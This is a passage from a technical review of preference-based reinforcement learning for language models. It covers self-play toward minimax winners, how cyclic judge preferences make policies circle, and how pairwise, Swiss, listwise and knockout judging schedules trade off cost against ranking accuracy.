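max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′).

No policy can guarantee a win rate above 1/2, because the opponent could copy it. A policy that guarantees 1/2 is a minimax winner, a distribution over options that no other option beats more than half the time. For the cycle above, the minimax winner gives each answer a probability of 1/3. If there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a direct comparison, the minimax winner gives that option all the probability. Maura-Rivero and colleagues call this distribution a maximal lottery and note that it is also robust to duplicate options, which can reverse the order of win rates in a group.

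The usual way to solve such a game is to train two policies against each other, which is unstable and takes twice the memory. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy is enough. If both players start out identical and follow the same rule, they stay identical, so a single policy can play against itself. With prompts and answers, SPO's theoretical update is a classic rule known as Hedge or multiplicative weights:

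π_new(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(η × p(y)),

where η is the step size and p(y) is the probability that y beats an answer from the current policy. GRPO pushes in a similar direction, but through gradient steps on weights that all answers share.

Their main theorem shows that, for any learning rule with low regret, the average of the policies over T rounds is within 2 × regret/T of a minimax winner. Regret is the total reward the best fixed choice would have earned minus the total the rule earned. For multiplicative weights, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The theorem gives no guarantee about the policy in the last round.

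The experiments show the same difference. With three options and cyclic preferences, SPO came very close to the minimax winner, while a method that first fitted a reward model usually settled on a single option. In a harder test, a simulated four-legged robot moved on a plane. Its final position lost to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice, positions further from the centre won. The minimax winner spreads its final positions evenly over all directions at some distance from the centre. SPO matched this on average, but the robot's final position kept moving in full circles during training.

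### Why the policy goes round

Let x_a, x_b and x_c be the probabilities of the three answers. If all verdicts are decisive and copies tie, then

p(a) = 1/2 + (x_b − x_c)/2,

and the formulas for b and c follow the same pattern. A policy that gives a half the time and the others a quarter each has p(a) = 0.5, p(b) = 0.375 and p(c) = 0.625. Training therefore raises c at the expense of b.

With very small steps, each probability grows at the rate p − 1/2. Biologists call this process replicator dynamics:

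dx_a/dt = x_a × (x_b − x_c)/2.

The three growth rates add to zero, so the product x_a × x_b × x_c never changes. The product is largest at the uniform mixture, so a policy that starts anywhere else circles the mixture without converging to it. Over one full circle, x_a returns to its starting value, so x_b − x_c averages zero. The same holds for the other pairs, so each answer still averages a third.

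This also shows that training is not climbing any fixed function. A function that rose all the way round would be higher at the end of the circle than at the start, although the policy is the same. The derivatives of the rewards give the same result:

| Change in the reward of | per unit of x_a | per unit of x_b | per unit of x_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| b | −1/2 | 0 | +1/2 |
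| c | +1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

If the rewards were the slopes of one function, this table (the Jacobian) would be symmetric, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Here it is antisymmetric, because more b helps a but more a hurts b. Subtracting a shared baseline from the three rewards can't make it symmetric. Gao and colleagues call this part of the update a "rotational field" and conclude that GRPO with such rewards does not follow the gradient of any objective. Each step improves the win rate against the current policy, but the next step has a different opponent.

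With finite steps, the policy spirals outward. Each multiplicative update scales the product of the three probabilities by (e^(η/2)/Z)³, where Z is the average of e^(η × p(y)) over the policy's answers. Because the average of p(y) is always 1/2, and an average of exponentials is larger than the exponential of the average, Z exceeds e^(η/2) and the product shrinks every round. Near the uniform mixture, a policy with a step size of 1 completes a circle in about 22 rounds, and its distance from the mixture grows by a factor of about 2.4. With a step size of 0.1, a circle takes about 218 rounds and the distance grows by 9%.

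*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes how play under multiplicative weights spirals out to the boundary, where some options have almost no probability, even if the equilibrium mixes all of them. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that play concentrates near single options when the updates use random samples, whereas the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors gives all three options equal probability.

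A language model could get stuck there. An answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. If all eight answers are equivalent, the group has no effect on training, even though an unsampled answer would beat them all. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies exploration as a key obstacle for methods of this kind. It shows that the standard iterative method can become exponentially less efficient as the penalty for leaving the reference policy weakens, and proposes a variant that explores deliberately.

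### Averaging, anchoring and looking ahead

Using the theorem's average means choosing one of the past policies at random and sampling the answer from it, which is not the same as averaging the models' weights. This is awkward with a language model because it requires keeping many checkpoints or training a new model to imitate the mixture. SPO's practical version does neither and returns the policy that does best on validation data.

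*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives the imitation approach a guarantee for long tasks. Its algorithm stores samples from earlier policies and can train a final policy to copy them, but by default it skips this step and returns the last policy. The algorithm learned at least as efficiently as SPO, within the margin of error, on 12 of 13 simulated control tasks. Only two of the 13 tasks had cyclic preferences.

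A penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy works differently, because it makes the last policy settle. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the usual form of the game, in which both players pay the penalty:

P(π beats π′) − τ × KL(π, π_ref) + τ × KL(π′, π_ref).

The KL penalty, with strength τ, grows as the policy moves away from the reference. At the equilibrium, π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(p(y)/τ). The penalty moves the policy toward this equilibrium, while the cyclic preferences move it around the equilibrium, so where training leads depends on which effect is stronger.

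Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, calculated the balance for a related method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), repeated over many rounds. Suppose each answer in the cycle beats the next with probability 1/2 + m, and the fixed reference is uniform. Let α measure how closely the penalty's reference follows the current policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for one that developers replace every round. Let λ be the share of opponents that come from the current policy. The policy keeps oscillating if

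α² + m²η²λ²/3 > 1.

With α = 1, the condition holds for any cycle and any step size, as long as some opponents come from the current policy. If α = 0.9, the judge is perfectly consistent and all opponents come from the current policy, a policy that starts near the uniform mixture returns to it when η is below about 1.5. Penalising the distance from the previous policy therefore slows the rotation, but only a reference that stays at least partly fixed can stop it. Mixing in opponents from a fixed source also helps, because it lowers λ.

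Anchoring makes the policy settle at a compromise between the minimax winner and the reference. "Optimistic" methods avoid this by predicting how the rewards will change. They replace p(y) with twice its current value minus its previous value, which damps the rotation. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that optimistic multiplicative weights converge to the equilibrium in the last round, without any penalty, if some equilibrium gives every option a positive probability. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general method for converting guarantees about the average into guarantees about the last round.

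However, these results assume exact rewards, and win rates from a group of eight are noisy. Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that even the optimistic method may fail to converge when feedback is noisy. They add a small "mutation" term to the update, which makes the policy settle near the equilibrium.

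### A moving opponent matters even without cycles

Suppose that answer c beats both a and b with probability 0.51, and that a beats b with probability 0.9. There is no cycle, and c is the Condorcet winner. But against a policy that gives each answer a third of the time, with copies tying as before, a has the highest Borda score, at 0.63, compared with 0.51 for c and 0.36 for b.

The lead of a depends on having b to beat:

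p(c) − p(a) = 0.01 − 0.4 × x_b.

As training removes b, the advantage of a disappears. Once b's share drops below 2.5%, c has the higher win rate. With very small steps, the shares develop as follows, where one unit of time is roughly ten rounds with η = 0.1:

| Time | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| 16 | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| 69 | 50% | under 0.1% | 50% |
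| 289 | 10% | under 0.1% | 90% |

A developer who stopped at time 16 would conclude that training favours a. So would one who used a fixed set of opponents, a third of each answer, however long training ran. Chen, He and colleagues prove more generally that, for IPO, no fixed distribution of opponents ranks the Condorcet winner first for every set of preferences. But for any particular set that has a Condorcet winner, some distribution does, and their proof builds one that gives more weight to the preferred responses. An improving policy shifts its own opponents toward those responses.

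The share of c keeps growing because its growth rate, p(c) − 1/2, stays positive as long as any other answer remains. Replicator dynamics guarantee this for any Condorcet winner. They also describe a natural-gradient method, which measures each step by how much it changes the answer probabilities. The guarantee requires exact win rates and very small steps. With η = 2, the share of c falls in the first round.

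An ordinary gradient step can break the guarantee too. If each answer has its own adjustable score, the gradient scales each score's update by the answer's probability, so common answers move faster. When the policy gives a, b and c 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the share of c falls even though c beats both others. In a real language model, raising one answer's probability also changes the probabilities of similar answers, so no such guarantee applies.

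A penalty can change the result permanently. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.04, the equilibrium policy produces c 55% of the time and a 45%. With τ = 0.1, it produces a 50% of the time, c 45% and b 5%, because the penalty keeps enough of b in the policy for a to stay ahead of c. This change may be harmless if the judge's 51% preference is only a small bias.

For problems with a clear winner, SPO guarantees an error that shrinks like 1/T instead of 1/√T. The simplest form of this guarantee requires the winner's margin over every rival to be larger than any margin between the rivals. This example is far from meeting that condition, so c takes a long time to win.

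### Keeping several preference dimensions apart

A single score per answer can't represent a cycle. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that can represent one, a trained network called the General Preference Model. It gives each answer a point in each of k planes. Within one plane, an answer beats another if its direction is less than half a turn ahead, so three answers whose directions are evenly spaced form a cycle. The network needs to process each answer only once, and simple arithmetic then gives all the comparisons.

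The method computes advantages in four steps:

1. In each plane, it averages an answer's scores against its groupmates.
2. It standardises these averages within each plane, as GRPO does with rewards, so that every plane has the same spread.
3. It adds up the results, with weights that the judge derives from the prompt.
4. It uses the total as the advantage in an otherwise standard GRPO update.

The method also tracks how much of the variation between answers each plane accounts for. If one plane's share grows too far above its level at the start of training, the policy may be exploiting a single quality such as length, so the method lowers that plane's weight and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

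Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with groups of eight and k = 3. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo and also reports a win rate that corrects for length:

| Method and judge | Length-corrected win rate | Plain win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Bradley–Terry model (8B) | 41.9 | 40.5 | 1,893 |
| GPO, General Preference Model (2B) | 37.7 | 48.3 | 2,582 |
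| General Preference Reinforcement Learning (8B) | 56.5 | 48.3 | 1,600 |

GPO, an earlier method, averages the judge's scores into one number and trains in separate rounds. Its plain win rate with the smaller judge matched the new method's, so much of the new method's advantage is that it wins as often with far shorter answers. It also scored higher than GRPO on MT-Bench, 8.33 to 7.69.

The number of planes mattered most. With k = 1, the length-corrected win rate was 44.2. Standardising all planes together instead of separately lowered the win rate by about 4 points. Turning off the monitor lowered it by 3.7 points after three epochs and 8.7 after five.

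These results support keeping several qualities separate, but they don't show that representing cycles helped, because the experiments did not compare prompts with and without cyclic preferences. The method still gives each answer one number, measured against the current policy. As with win rates, three answers that form an even cycle in a plane all tie, with average scores of zero there, and the update can rotate if one of them becomes more common. Umer and colleagues offer no guarantee that the monitor's adjustments converge and warn that bad settings could make them oscillate. They add that standardising each plane amplifies any bias the judge has there.

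*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further weakness in the judge itself. In a single plane, no answer can beat every member of a cycle, because the cycle surrounds the centre and some member is always ahead. More planes make this possible for some cycles, but for any fixed number of planes there are still cycles that no answer can beat in full. Huang and colleagues solve this by adding an ordinary score to the cyclic part, so that a clearly better answer can win regardless of the cycle. This improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 1.23 points with a two-billion-parameter judge. Training begins with the ordinary score and gradually brings in the cyclic part.

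### Do language models actually go round in circles?

The clearest demonstrations of circling come from simulated robots and small tables of preferences. Chen, He and colleagues came somewhat closer to practice by using human ratings from the HelpSteer dataset to build preference tables, each covering four model responses to one prompt. Simulated policies oscillated on cyclic tables, and did so more strongly when the step size was larger or the reference followed the policy more closely.

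Only 118 of the tables were cyclic, while 4,924 had a strong, consistent order. The tables were also built in a way that encouraged cycles, because each pair was judged on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or verbosity. On the tables with a consistent order, the settings that increased oscillation made the policy collapse onto the best response. For most prompts, this loss of variety is probably a more immediate risk than oscillation.

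Methods based on the same game work with language models. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduce SPPO, which samples several answers per prompt, estimates each one's win rate with a small pairwise judge and trains the policy to match the multiplicative update. SPPO raised a Mistral model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by more than 11 points, to 28.5%. Its guarantee, like SPO's, applies to the average of the policies, whereas the benchmark scores are for individual models. The standard procedure also runs for only three rounds, which gives a policy little chance to complete a cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues found in small controlled experiments that language models trained on the game handled cyclic preferences better than models given standard training, but the experiments did not use a real judge's verdicts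 on long answers.

One finding suggests that a policy is unlikely to circle on a large scale when the judge is good. Although GPT-4-Turbo gave contradictory verdicts on individual instructions, Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models once they averaged its verdicts over the whole benchmark. A policy would circle as a whole, for instance from brief answers to detailed ones and back, only if a cycle in the judge's preferences persisted across many prompts. However, the 20 models were not successive versions of one policy, and training can expose weaknesses in a judge that ordinary models don't reveal.

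Developers could check for circling by saving checkpoints and having the judge compare their answers on held-out prompts. If each checkpoint beats the one before it but the latest loses to a much earlier one, the policy has circled. Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints would show steady progress.

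## What does judging every pair cost, and how few comparisons are enough?

A full round robin of K answers takes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, and judging each pair in both orders doubles that. A pointwise judge needs one call per answer however large the group is, but the round robin's cost per answer grows with the group:

| Group size | Calls, one order | Calls, both orders | Calls per answer, one order |
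|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 120 | 240 | 7.5 |
| 32 | 496 | 992 | 15.5 |

A training run repeats this judging for every prompt. Zhou and colleagues trained on 480 answers per step, in groups of eight, for 1,500 steps. Judging every pair within each group in one order would take 1,680 calls per step, or about 2.5 million over the run. Splitting the same 480 answers into groups of 32 would raise the total to about 11 million calls.

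Each judge call uses more tokens when the answers are long, and in a group of eight, the judge reads every answer seven times. According to Zhou and colleagues, two complete reasoning traces can exceed 160,000 tokens, so the 28 pairs in one group could take about 4.5 million tokens. They therefore show the judge only the concise reasoning in the policy's final response. Wu and colleagues train software agents that work through dozens of steps. They remove the agent's thinking, keep its actions and shorten long tool outputs.

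Long answers also finish at very different times. The slowest answer in a group of eight is in seven of the 28 comparisons, and none of those can start until it is complete. If the judge has spare capacity, the seven can run in parallel. Otherwise they queue while the rest of the group waits. Some systems keep updating the policy in the meantime, so the delayed answers come from an outdated version of it.

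Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, timed three judges built on the same 32-billion-parameter model, using the same hardware:

| Judge | Judging time per step | Total reinforcement learning time |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, score only | 133 s | 38 h |
| Pointwise, with a written critique | 210 s | 47 h |
| Pairwise, with written reasoning | 560 s | 108 h |

The pointwise judge with critiques took 22 hours longer to train than the pairwise one, but it saved 39 hours overall. A developer could also use the saved time to grade each answer more than once. Averaging two grades per answer cut this judge's ties from 8.2% to 2.3% of pairs. With four grades per answer, it used the same amount of compute as the pairwise judge and trained a model that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. This judge was trained to score on about 21,000 preference pairs, so the result may not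 hold for an off-the-shelf model.

### Why a win rate misleads when pairs are missing

Skipping some pairs saves judge calls, but linking K answers into one ranking still takes at least K − 1 comparisons, or seven for a group of eight. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) uses this minimum, drawing a new random set of connecting pairs for each trial.

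A schedule with so few pairs can give an unreliable ranking. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) ranked language models using a fixed total number of judgments while reducing the number of pairs compared. With the minimum number of pairs, the ranking correlated at 0.613 with the one from the full schedule. With modestly more pairs, the correlation rose above 0.8. Judging the same few pairs many times did not make up for the missing ones.

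When pairs are missing, win rates also depend on which opponents an answer was compared with. Suppose a judge compares only five pairs among six answers. Answers a and b each beat c, c beats d, and d beats both e and f. Then d has a win rate of 2/3 and c only 1/3, although c beat d. In a full round robin with consistent verdicts, c would win three of its five comparisons and d two.

The Bradley–Terry model can correct for opponents because it estimates all the strengths together. The fit chooses the strengths s_i that minimise

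−Σ [w_ij log σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − w_ij) log σ(s_j − s_i)] + (λ/2) × Σ s_i²,

where the first sum covers only the pairs that the judge compared. The first part measures how badly the strengths explain the verdicts. The penalty in the second part keeps the strengths finite, which matters more with few comparisons, because they often contain no contradictions. At the best fit, every answer satisfies

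Σ (w_ij − σ(s_i − s_j)) = λ × s_i, summing over the opponents that i met.

The left side is the number of wins the answer has, minus the number the model expects against those particular opponents. For the six answers, the fit gives:

| Answer | Record | Win rate | Strength, λ = 0.1 | Strength, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | beat c | 1 | 1.78 | 0.63 |
| c | lost to a and b, beat d | 1/3 | 0.24 | −0.13 |
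| d | lost to c, beat e and f | 2/3 | −0.24 | 0.13 |
| e, f | lost to d | 0 | −1.78 | −0.63 |

With λ = 0.1, the model gives c an 18% chance of beating a, an 18% chance of beating b, and a 62% chance of beating d. These add up to 0.98 expected wins for c, which has one actual win. The expected total for d is 2.02, and it has two actual wins. The model therefore correctly ranks c above d.

With λ = 0.5, the order of c and d is wrong again. A strong penalty keeps all the strengths close to zero, so the fit makes little distinction between opponents and the ranking again depends on wins minus losses. In this example, the order changes at a λ of about 0.23. Zhou and colleagues' objective counts every verdict twice and uses a penalty weight of 1, which is equivalent to λ = 0.5. Their schedule covers many more of the pairs, so the distortion is probably smaller, but the penalty is worth checking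 whenever a schedule is sparse.

The fit also assumes that the judge's preferences contain no cycles. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, a full set of verdicts gives all three the same strength and an advantage of zero. If the schedule leaves out the comparison between c and a, the fit ranks a above c, and GRPO gives a, b and c advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Leaving out the comparison between a and b instead would put b first and a last, so the choice of pairs determines which answer training reinforces. A sparse schedule also misses many of the cycles that a full round robin would reveal.

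### Three opponents for each new answer

*Reasoning Arena* combines an incomplete schedule with a Bradley–Terry fit. As noted earlier, it uses the judge only for groups that are all correct or all wrong. Ordinary training discards such groups and generates more answers to fill the batch. The comparisons work as follows:

1. The second answer to finish meets the first, and the third meets both.
2. Each later answer meets the current best, median and worst answers, according to the win rates so far.
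3. The judge picks a winner or declares a tie. A win can count as slightly less than 1, which softens the verdict.
4. When all the answers are in, a Bradley–Terry fit estimates their strengths, and min–max scaling turns these into rewards from 0 to 1.

A group of eight answers needs at most 1 + 2 + 5 × 3 = 18 calls. For a group of K answers the maximum is 3K − 6, which gives 42 calls for 16 answers and 90 for 32. In the group of eight, the longest wait for an answer's score is three comparisons instead of seven.

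A middling answer will usually lose to the best of the three opponents and beat the worst, so most of the new information comes from comparing it with the median one. Two middling answers on the same side of the median can finish with identical records.

To save more calls, the method judges each pair only once, with the two answers in random order. Position bias then adds noise to individual verdicts but does not consistently favour any answer.

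Zhou and colleagues trained Ministral 3 8B, with the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath-V2 as the judge. The judge also saw the correct answer. The scores are averages over six benchmarks of mathematics, science and coding:

| Reward | Judge calls per group, averaged over all groups | Answers generated per step | Time per step, relative to answer key only | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key only | 0 | 908 | 100% | 46.3 |
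| Pointwise judge for all-correct and all-wrong groups | 3.8 | 660 | 60% | 51.3 |
| Round robin for every group | 28 | 465 | 59% | 51.6 |
| Round robin for all-correct and all-wrong groups | 12.5 | 459 | 59% | 53.5 |
| Three opponents for all-correct and all-wrong groups | 7.7 | 455 | 73% | 53.9 |

The last two methods generated almost 50% fewer answers than training with the answer key alone and took 41% and 27% less time per step. These savings come from using groups that ordinary training discards, rather than from less judging. Running a round robin for every group took about as long per step as running one for fewer than half the groups. The version with three opponents made fewer judge calls than the round robin but was slower because its policy wrote longer reasoning.

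Zhou and colleagues ran the judge on extra hardware with enough capacity to avoid queues, so judge calls had little effect on the time per step. The time savings do not account for the cost of that hardware, so training was faster but not necessarily cheaper. Fewer calls would still reduce the cost of judging, and would shorten training where judge capacity is limited.

The smaller schedule did not visibly harm the model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the round robin was about 3 points ahead on the 2024 and 2025 problems, and the three-opponent version was 4.4 points ahead on the 2026 problems. These gaps are much larger than the 0.4-point difference in the averages, so that difference means little, and a small loss from skipping pairs could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment also changed the schedule and the scoring rule together, so we can't tell how much the Bradley–Terry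 fit contributed.

### Swiss-style rounds

Chess tournaments often use the Swiss system, in which players with similar records meet and nobody is eliminated. Wu and colleagues adapted it for software agents. When a group has at least five attempts to compare, their scheduler sorts them by wins and pairs neighbours, avoiding rematches where possible. It runs ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 2 rounds for n attempts, up to a maximum of n − 1. Smaller groups get a full round robin.

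| Attempts compared | Every pair | Swiss-style schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 6 | 15 | 15 |
| 7 | 21 | 15 |
| 8 | 28 | 20 |

By the same formula, 16 attempts would need 48 comparisons instead of 120, and 32 would need 112 instead of 496. The main version of the method compares only failed attempts, so a group of eight with four failures needs six comparisons either way.

Fewer rounds would save more judge calls but leave the middle of the ranking unreliable. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026) notes that with eight players and three rounds, even if the better player always wins, the Swiss system correctly places the first and last players but not those in between.

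For example, number the answers 1 to 8 from best to worst and suppose that the first round pairs each odd number with the next even one. After three rounds, the third-best answer can have one win because it lost to the two best, while the sixth-best has two because it beat the two worst. GRPO would give the third-best an advantage of −0.58 and the sixth-best +0.58. No chain of wins connects the two answers, and a Bradley–Terry fit still places the sixth-best slightly ahead. Such errors can be acceptable in a sports tournament held mainly to find a champion, but group-relative training uses the reward of every answer.

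Each Swiss round also has to wait for the previous one, because the pairings depend on earlier results. Elimination brackets have the same drawback. Five Swiss rounds require five judge calls in sequence, whereas a round robin can run all 28 comparisons at once after the answers arrive.

Wu and colleagues found gains on three benchmarks of software and command-line tasks. Each cell shows the percentage of tasks solved after training with test results alone, then with the added comparison rewards:

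| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench-Live | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 270 steps | 31.0 → 33.2 | 7.1 → 8.7 | 7.1 → 7.9 |
| 14B, 400 steps | 32.1 → 34.7 | 6.3 → 8.1 | 6.7 → 8.2 |
| 32B, 270 steps | 34.4 → 35.5 | 7.7 → 8.6 | 4.9 → 5.6 |

All nine results improved, although some of the gains are tiny. On Terminal-Bench they amount to two to four more successes in 267 attempts.

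The comparisons added about 20% to the training time of the 14-billion-parameter model on the same hardware. The policy acted as its own judge, so Wu and colleagues did not need to run a second model. Longer training was not a good substitute for comparisons, since 400 steps with test results alone gave a lower score on SWE-bench Verified than 270 steps with comparisons. Wu and colleagues did not train a version that compared every pair, so the effect of skipping some comparisons is unknown.

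### Ranking the whole group in one call

A listwise judge sees all the answers at once and returns a ranking or a set of scores. For a group of eight, one call replaces 28 pairwise calls, and the judge reads each answer once instead of seven times. The rewards can then come from the ranks, as they do after a tournament.

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter judge to score and rank whole groups of answers according to a principle stated in plain language. On their own benchmark, it ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly. The same model trained on the data as separate pairs reached 73.2%, little better than its 71.3% before training. This suggests that whole rankings help train a judge, but it doesn't show that an off-the-shelf judge ranks eight answers as well as it compares two.

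Liu and colleagues tested that more directly by including a listwise reward in the training experiment described earlier:

| | Pointwise | Listwise | Pairwise win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, 14B model | 48.4 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| Arena-Hard, 8B model | 50.2 | 50.8 | 51.9 |
| WritingBench, 14B model | 8.12 | 8.24 | 8.44 |
| WritingBench, 8B model | 7.86 | 8.11 | 8.39 |

On these two benchmarks, the listwise reward always scored between the other two, usually closer to the pointwise one. The order was not consistent on MT-Bench. Wu and colleagues also tried judging whole groups with scores from 1 to 5. They saw no clear improvement in preliminary tests, but they did not tune the method.

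Listwise judging makes order effects harder to remove. A pair has only two orders, so a judge can try both, but eight answers have 40,320. Song and colleagues point out that the scores can also shift when the set of answers changes. A complete ranking cannot contain a cycle, so it hides the contradictions that would show the judge was unsure. Long answers may also not fit into a single prompt. If two reasoning traces take up 160,000 tokens, eight take up 640,000.

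*RankBuffer* limits these problems by ranking only small sets of similar answers. For each prompt, it keeps a list of earlier responses in order of quality. The judge places each new answer on this list, in separate calls that can run in parallel, and then makes listwise comparisons only among new answers that fall in the same gap in the list. With groups of eight, four passes through 1,000 prompts took about 36,900 calls, or roughly nine per group.

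The trained model's average score over four benchmarks was 3.8 points higher than with the best pointwise reward. It was nearly as high as with the strongest ranking-based method in the comparison, and training used less than half as many judge tokens as that method. The same Qwen3 model judged both the training responses and all four benchmarks, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge. The token savings depend on reusing prompts, because a new prompt has no earlier responses to compare with.

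## Can a knockout bracket replace a round robin?

A knockout bracket saves comparisons by dropping each answer after its first loss. Each match removes one answer, so a bracket for K answers needs K − 1 matches. With eight answers, that means seven matches (four in the first round, two semifinals and a final), whereas a full round robin takes 28.

The number of matches an answer wins shows how long it survived, and it can serve as the reward:

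| | Champion | Losing finalist | Losing semifinalists (2) | First-round losers (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GRPO advantage | +2.02 | +1.07 | +0.12 | −0.83 |

In a knockout bracket, the half of the group that loses in the first round ties for last. An answer that loses narrowly to the eventual champion in that round gets the same advantage as one far worse than all the others. A round robin with a clear order would space the eight advantages evenly from +1.53 to −1.53.

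In a knockout bracket, an answer's advantage is positive exactly when it wins its first match, so a single verdict determines whether training makes that answer more or less probable. If an answer beats each groupmate with probability 63.5%, a round robin of eight gives it a positive advantage 77% of the time, compared with only 63.5% for one bracket.

Brackets are better at finding the best answer than at ranking the rest. As Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016) note in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, a competitor that beats every other wins any single-elimination bracket, whatever the draw. But if the judge makes no mistakes and the draw is random, the second-best of eight answers has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round, in which case it finishes with no wins, the same as the worst answer.

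Simulations of sports tournaments also show that round robins usually recover the true ranking better than knockouts, according to a review by Devriesere, Csató and Goossens (2024), *Tournament design*. Knockouts become more accurate when players drop out only after a second loss (double elimination), or when the whole bracket is played several times.

### When the draw picks the champion

The draw matters even more when the verdicts contain a cycle. Suppose that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and that all three beat d. Four answers allow three different draws:

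| First-round matches | Final | Champion |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b, c beats d | c beats a | c |
| c beats a, b beats d | b beats c | b |
| b beats c, a beats d | a beats b | a |

The answer that meets d in the first round always wins the bracket. The other two play each other, and because the three form a cycle, the winner of that match then loses to the answer that met d.

If the reward is the number of wins, the champion gets an advantage of +1.51, the losing finalist +0.30 and the other two −0.90 each. Answer a can therefore receive any of these three advantages, depending on the draw, even though the judge's verdict on every pair stays the same. Under the first draw, b gets the same advantage as d, even though b would have beaten d. A round robin gives a, b and c +0.58 each and d −1.73, which matches the judge's verdicts because they don't separate a, b and c but do place d below them.

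The draw can strongly affect who wins even when verdicts are uncertain. In *Robust Draws in Balanced Knockout Tournaments*, Chatterjee, Ibsen-Jensen and Tkadlec (2016) give a four-player example in which one player has a 72.9% chance of winning under one draw and no chance under the other two. In *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?*, Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams (2015) show that in large tournaments with a true order and only rare upsets, every player is likely to have some draw that would make it win.

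These results describe what a carefully chosen draw could do, and a random draw of eight answers will seldom be so extreme. Cycles are also fairly uncommon with a good judge. The more frequent problem is probably that two strong answers meet early.

### How ArenaRL seeds the bracket

Sports organisers use seeding to keep strong players apart in the early rounds. They rank the players beforehand and pair the highest with the lowest. Answers that a policy has just produced have no such ranking, so Zhang and colleagues use extra comparisons to create one. For a group of eight, ArenaRL works as follows:

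1. The policy writes one answer by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token. This answer is the anchor. The policy samples the other seven with some randomness.
2. The judge compares each of the seven with the anchor and scores both answers. It does this in both orders and adds the scores. The anchor's own score is its average over the seven comparisons.
3. These scores determine the seeds from 1 to 8. In the first round, seed 1 meets seed 8, 2 meets 7, 3 meets 6 and 4 meets 5.
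4. The answer with the higher total score wins each match, again over both orders, and the loser drops out.
5. The final ranking depends first on how far each answer got. Among answers that lost in the same round, the one with the higher accumulated score, including its seeding score, ranks higher.
6. The reward is 1 − rank/7, with the champion at rank 0, so the advantages are the same as in a round robin with a clear order.

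For a group of eight, the seeding and the bracket take seven comparisons each, so the method needs 14 comparisons, while a round robin needs 28. For a group of 16, it needs 30 instead of 120.

The matches alone settle only first and second place. The tie-break in step 5 uses accumulated scores to separate third from fourth place and to rank the bottom four, so six of the eight rewards depend partly on scores, even though ArenaRL was meant to avoid relying on the judge's compressed scores. Each first-round loser has scores from just two comparisons, and its second opponent differs from those of most other losers. These scores may still be more informative than pointwise ones, since the judge gives them while comparing two answers.

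The anchor also receives a reward and is used in the update. But the anchor is a greedy answer, and the usual derivation of GRPO assumes that every answer is a random sample from the policy.

If the seeds are right, the four best answers can't meet in the first round, and the best two can meet only in the final. In ArenaRL, the winner of the match between seeds 1 and 8 then plays the winner of the match between seeds 3 and 6, instead of the winner between 4 and 5 as in a standard sports bracket. Devriesere and colleagues list this arrangement as a possible improvement. Under one common model of winning chances, the standard bracket makes the second-strongest of eight players more likely to reach the final than the strongest.

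Seeding does not solve the problem of cycles. In the example with a, b, c and d, suppose the seeding correctly puts d last. Whichever of the other three is the top seed then meets d in the first round and becomes champion. The reward now depends on the seeding scores instead of a random draw. If those scores favour long answers, the longest of the three wins in every such group, whereas a random draw would only add noise.

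### Five schedules compared

Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model with five schedules, using groups of eight. They tested it on Open-Travel, their benchmark of 250 travel-planning requests split evenly across five subtasks. The score is the share of decided comparisons in which judges preferred the model's answer to a reference answer from a strong closed model. The last column averages the scores for the four subtasks other than Search, which asks for places near a given location.

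| Schedule | Comparisons per group | Mean win rate | Search | Mean of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4 | 29.7 | 13.1 |
| Anchor comparisons only | 7 | 27.8 | 41.3 | 24.4 |
| Swiss system, three rounds | 12 | 28.3 | 43.0 | 24.6 |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2 | 52.4 | 24.6 |
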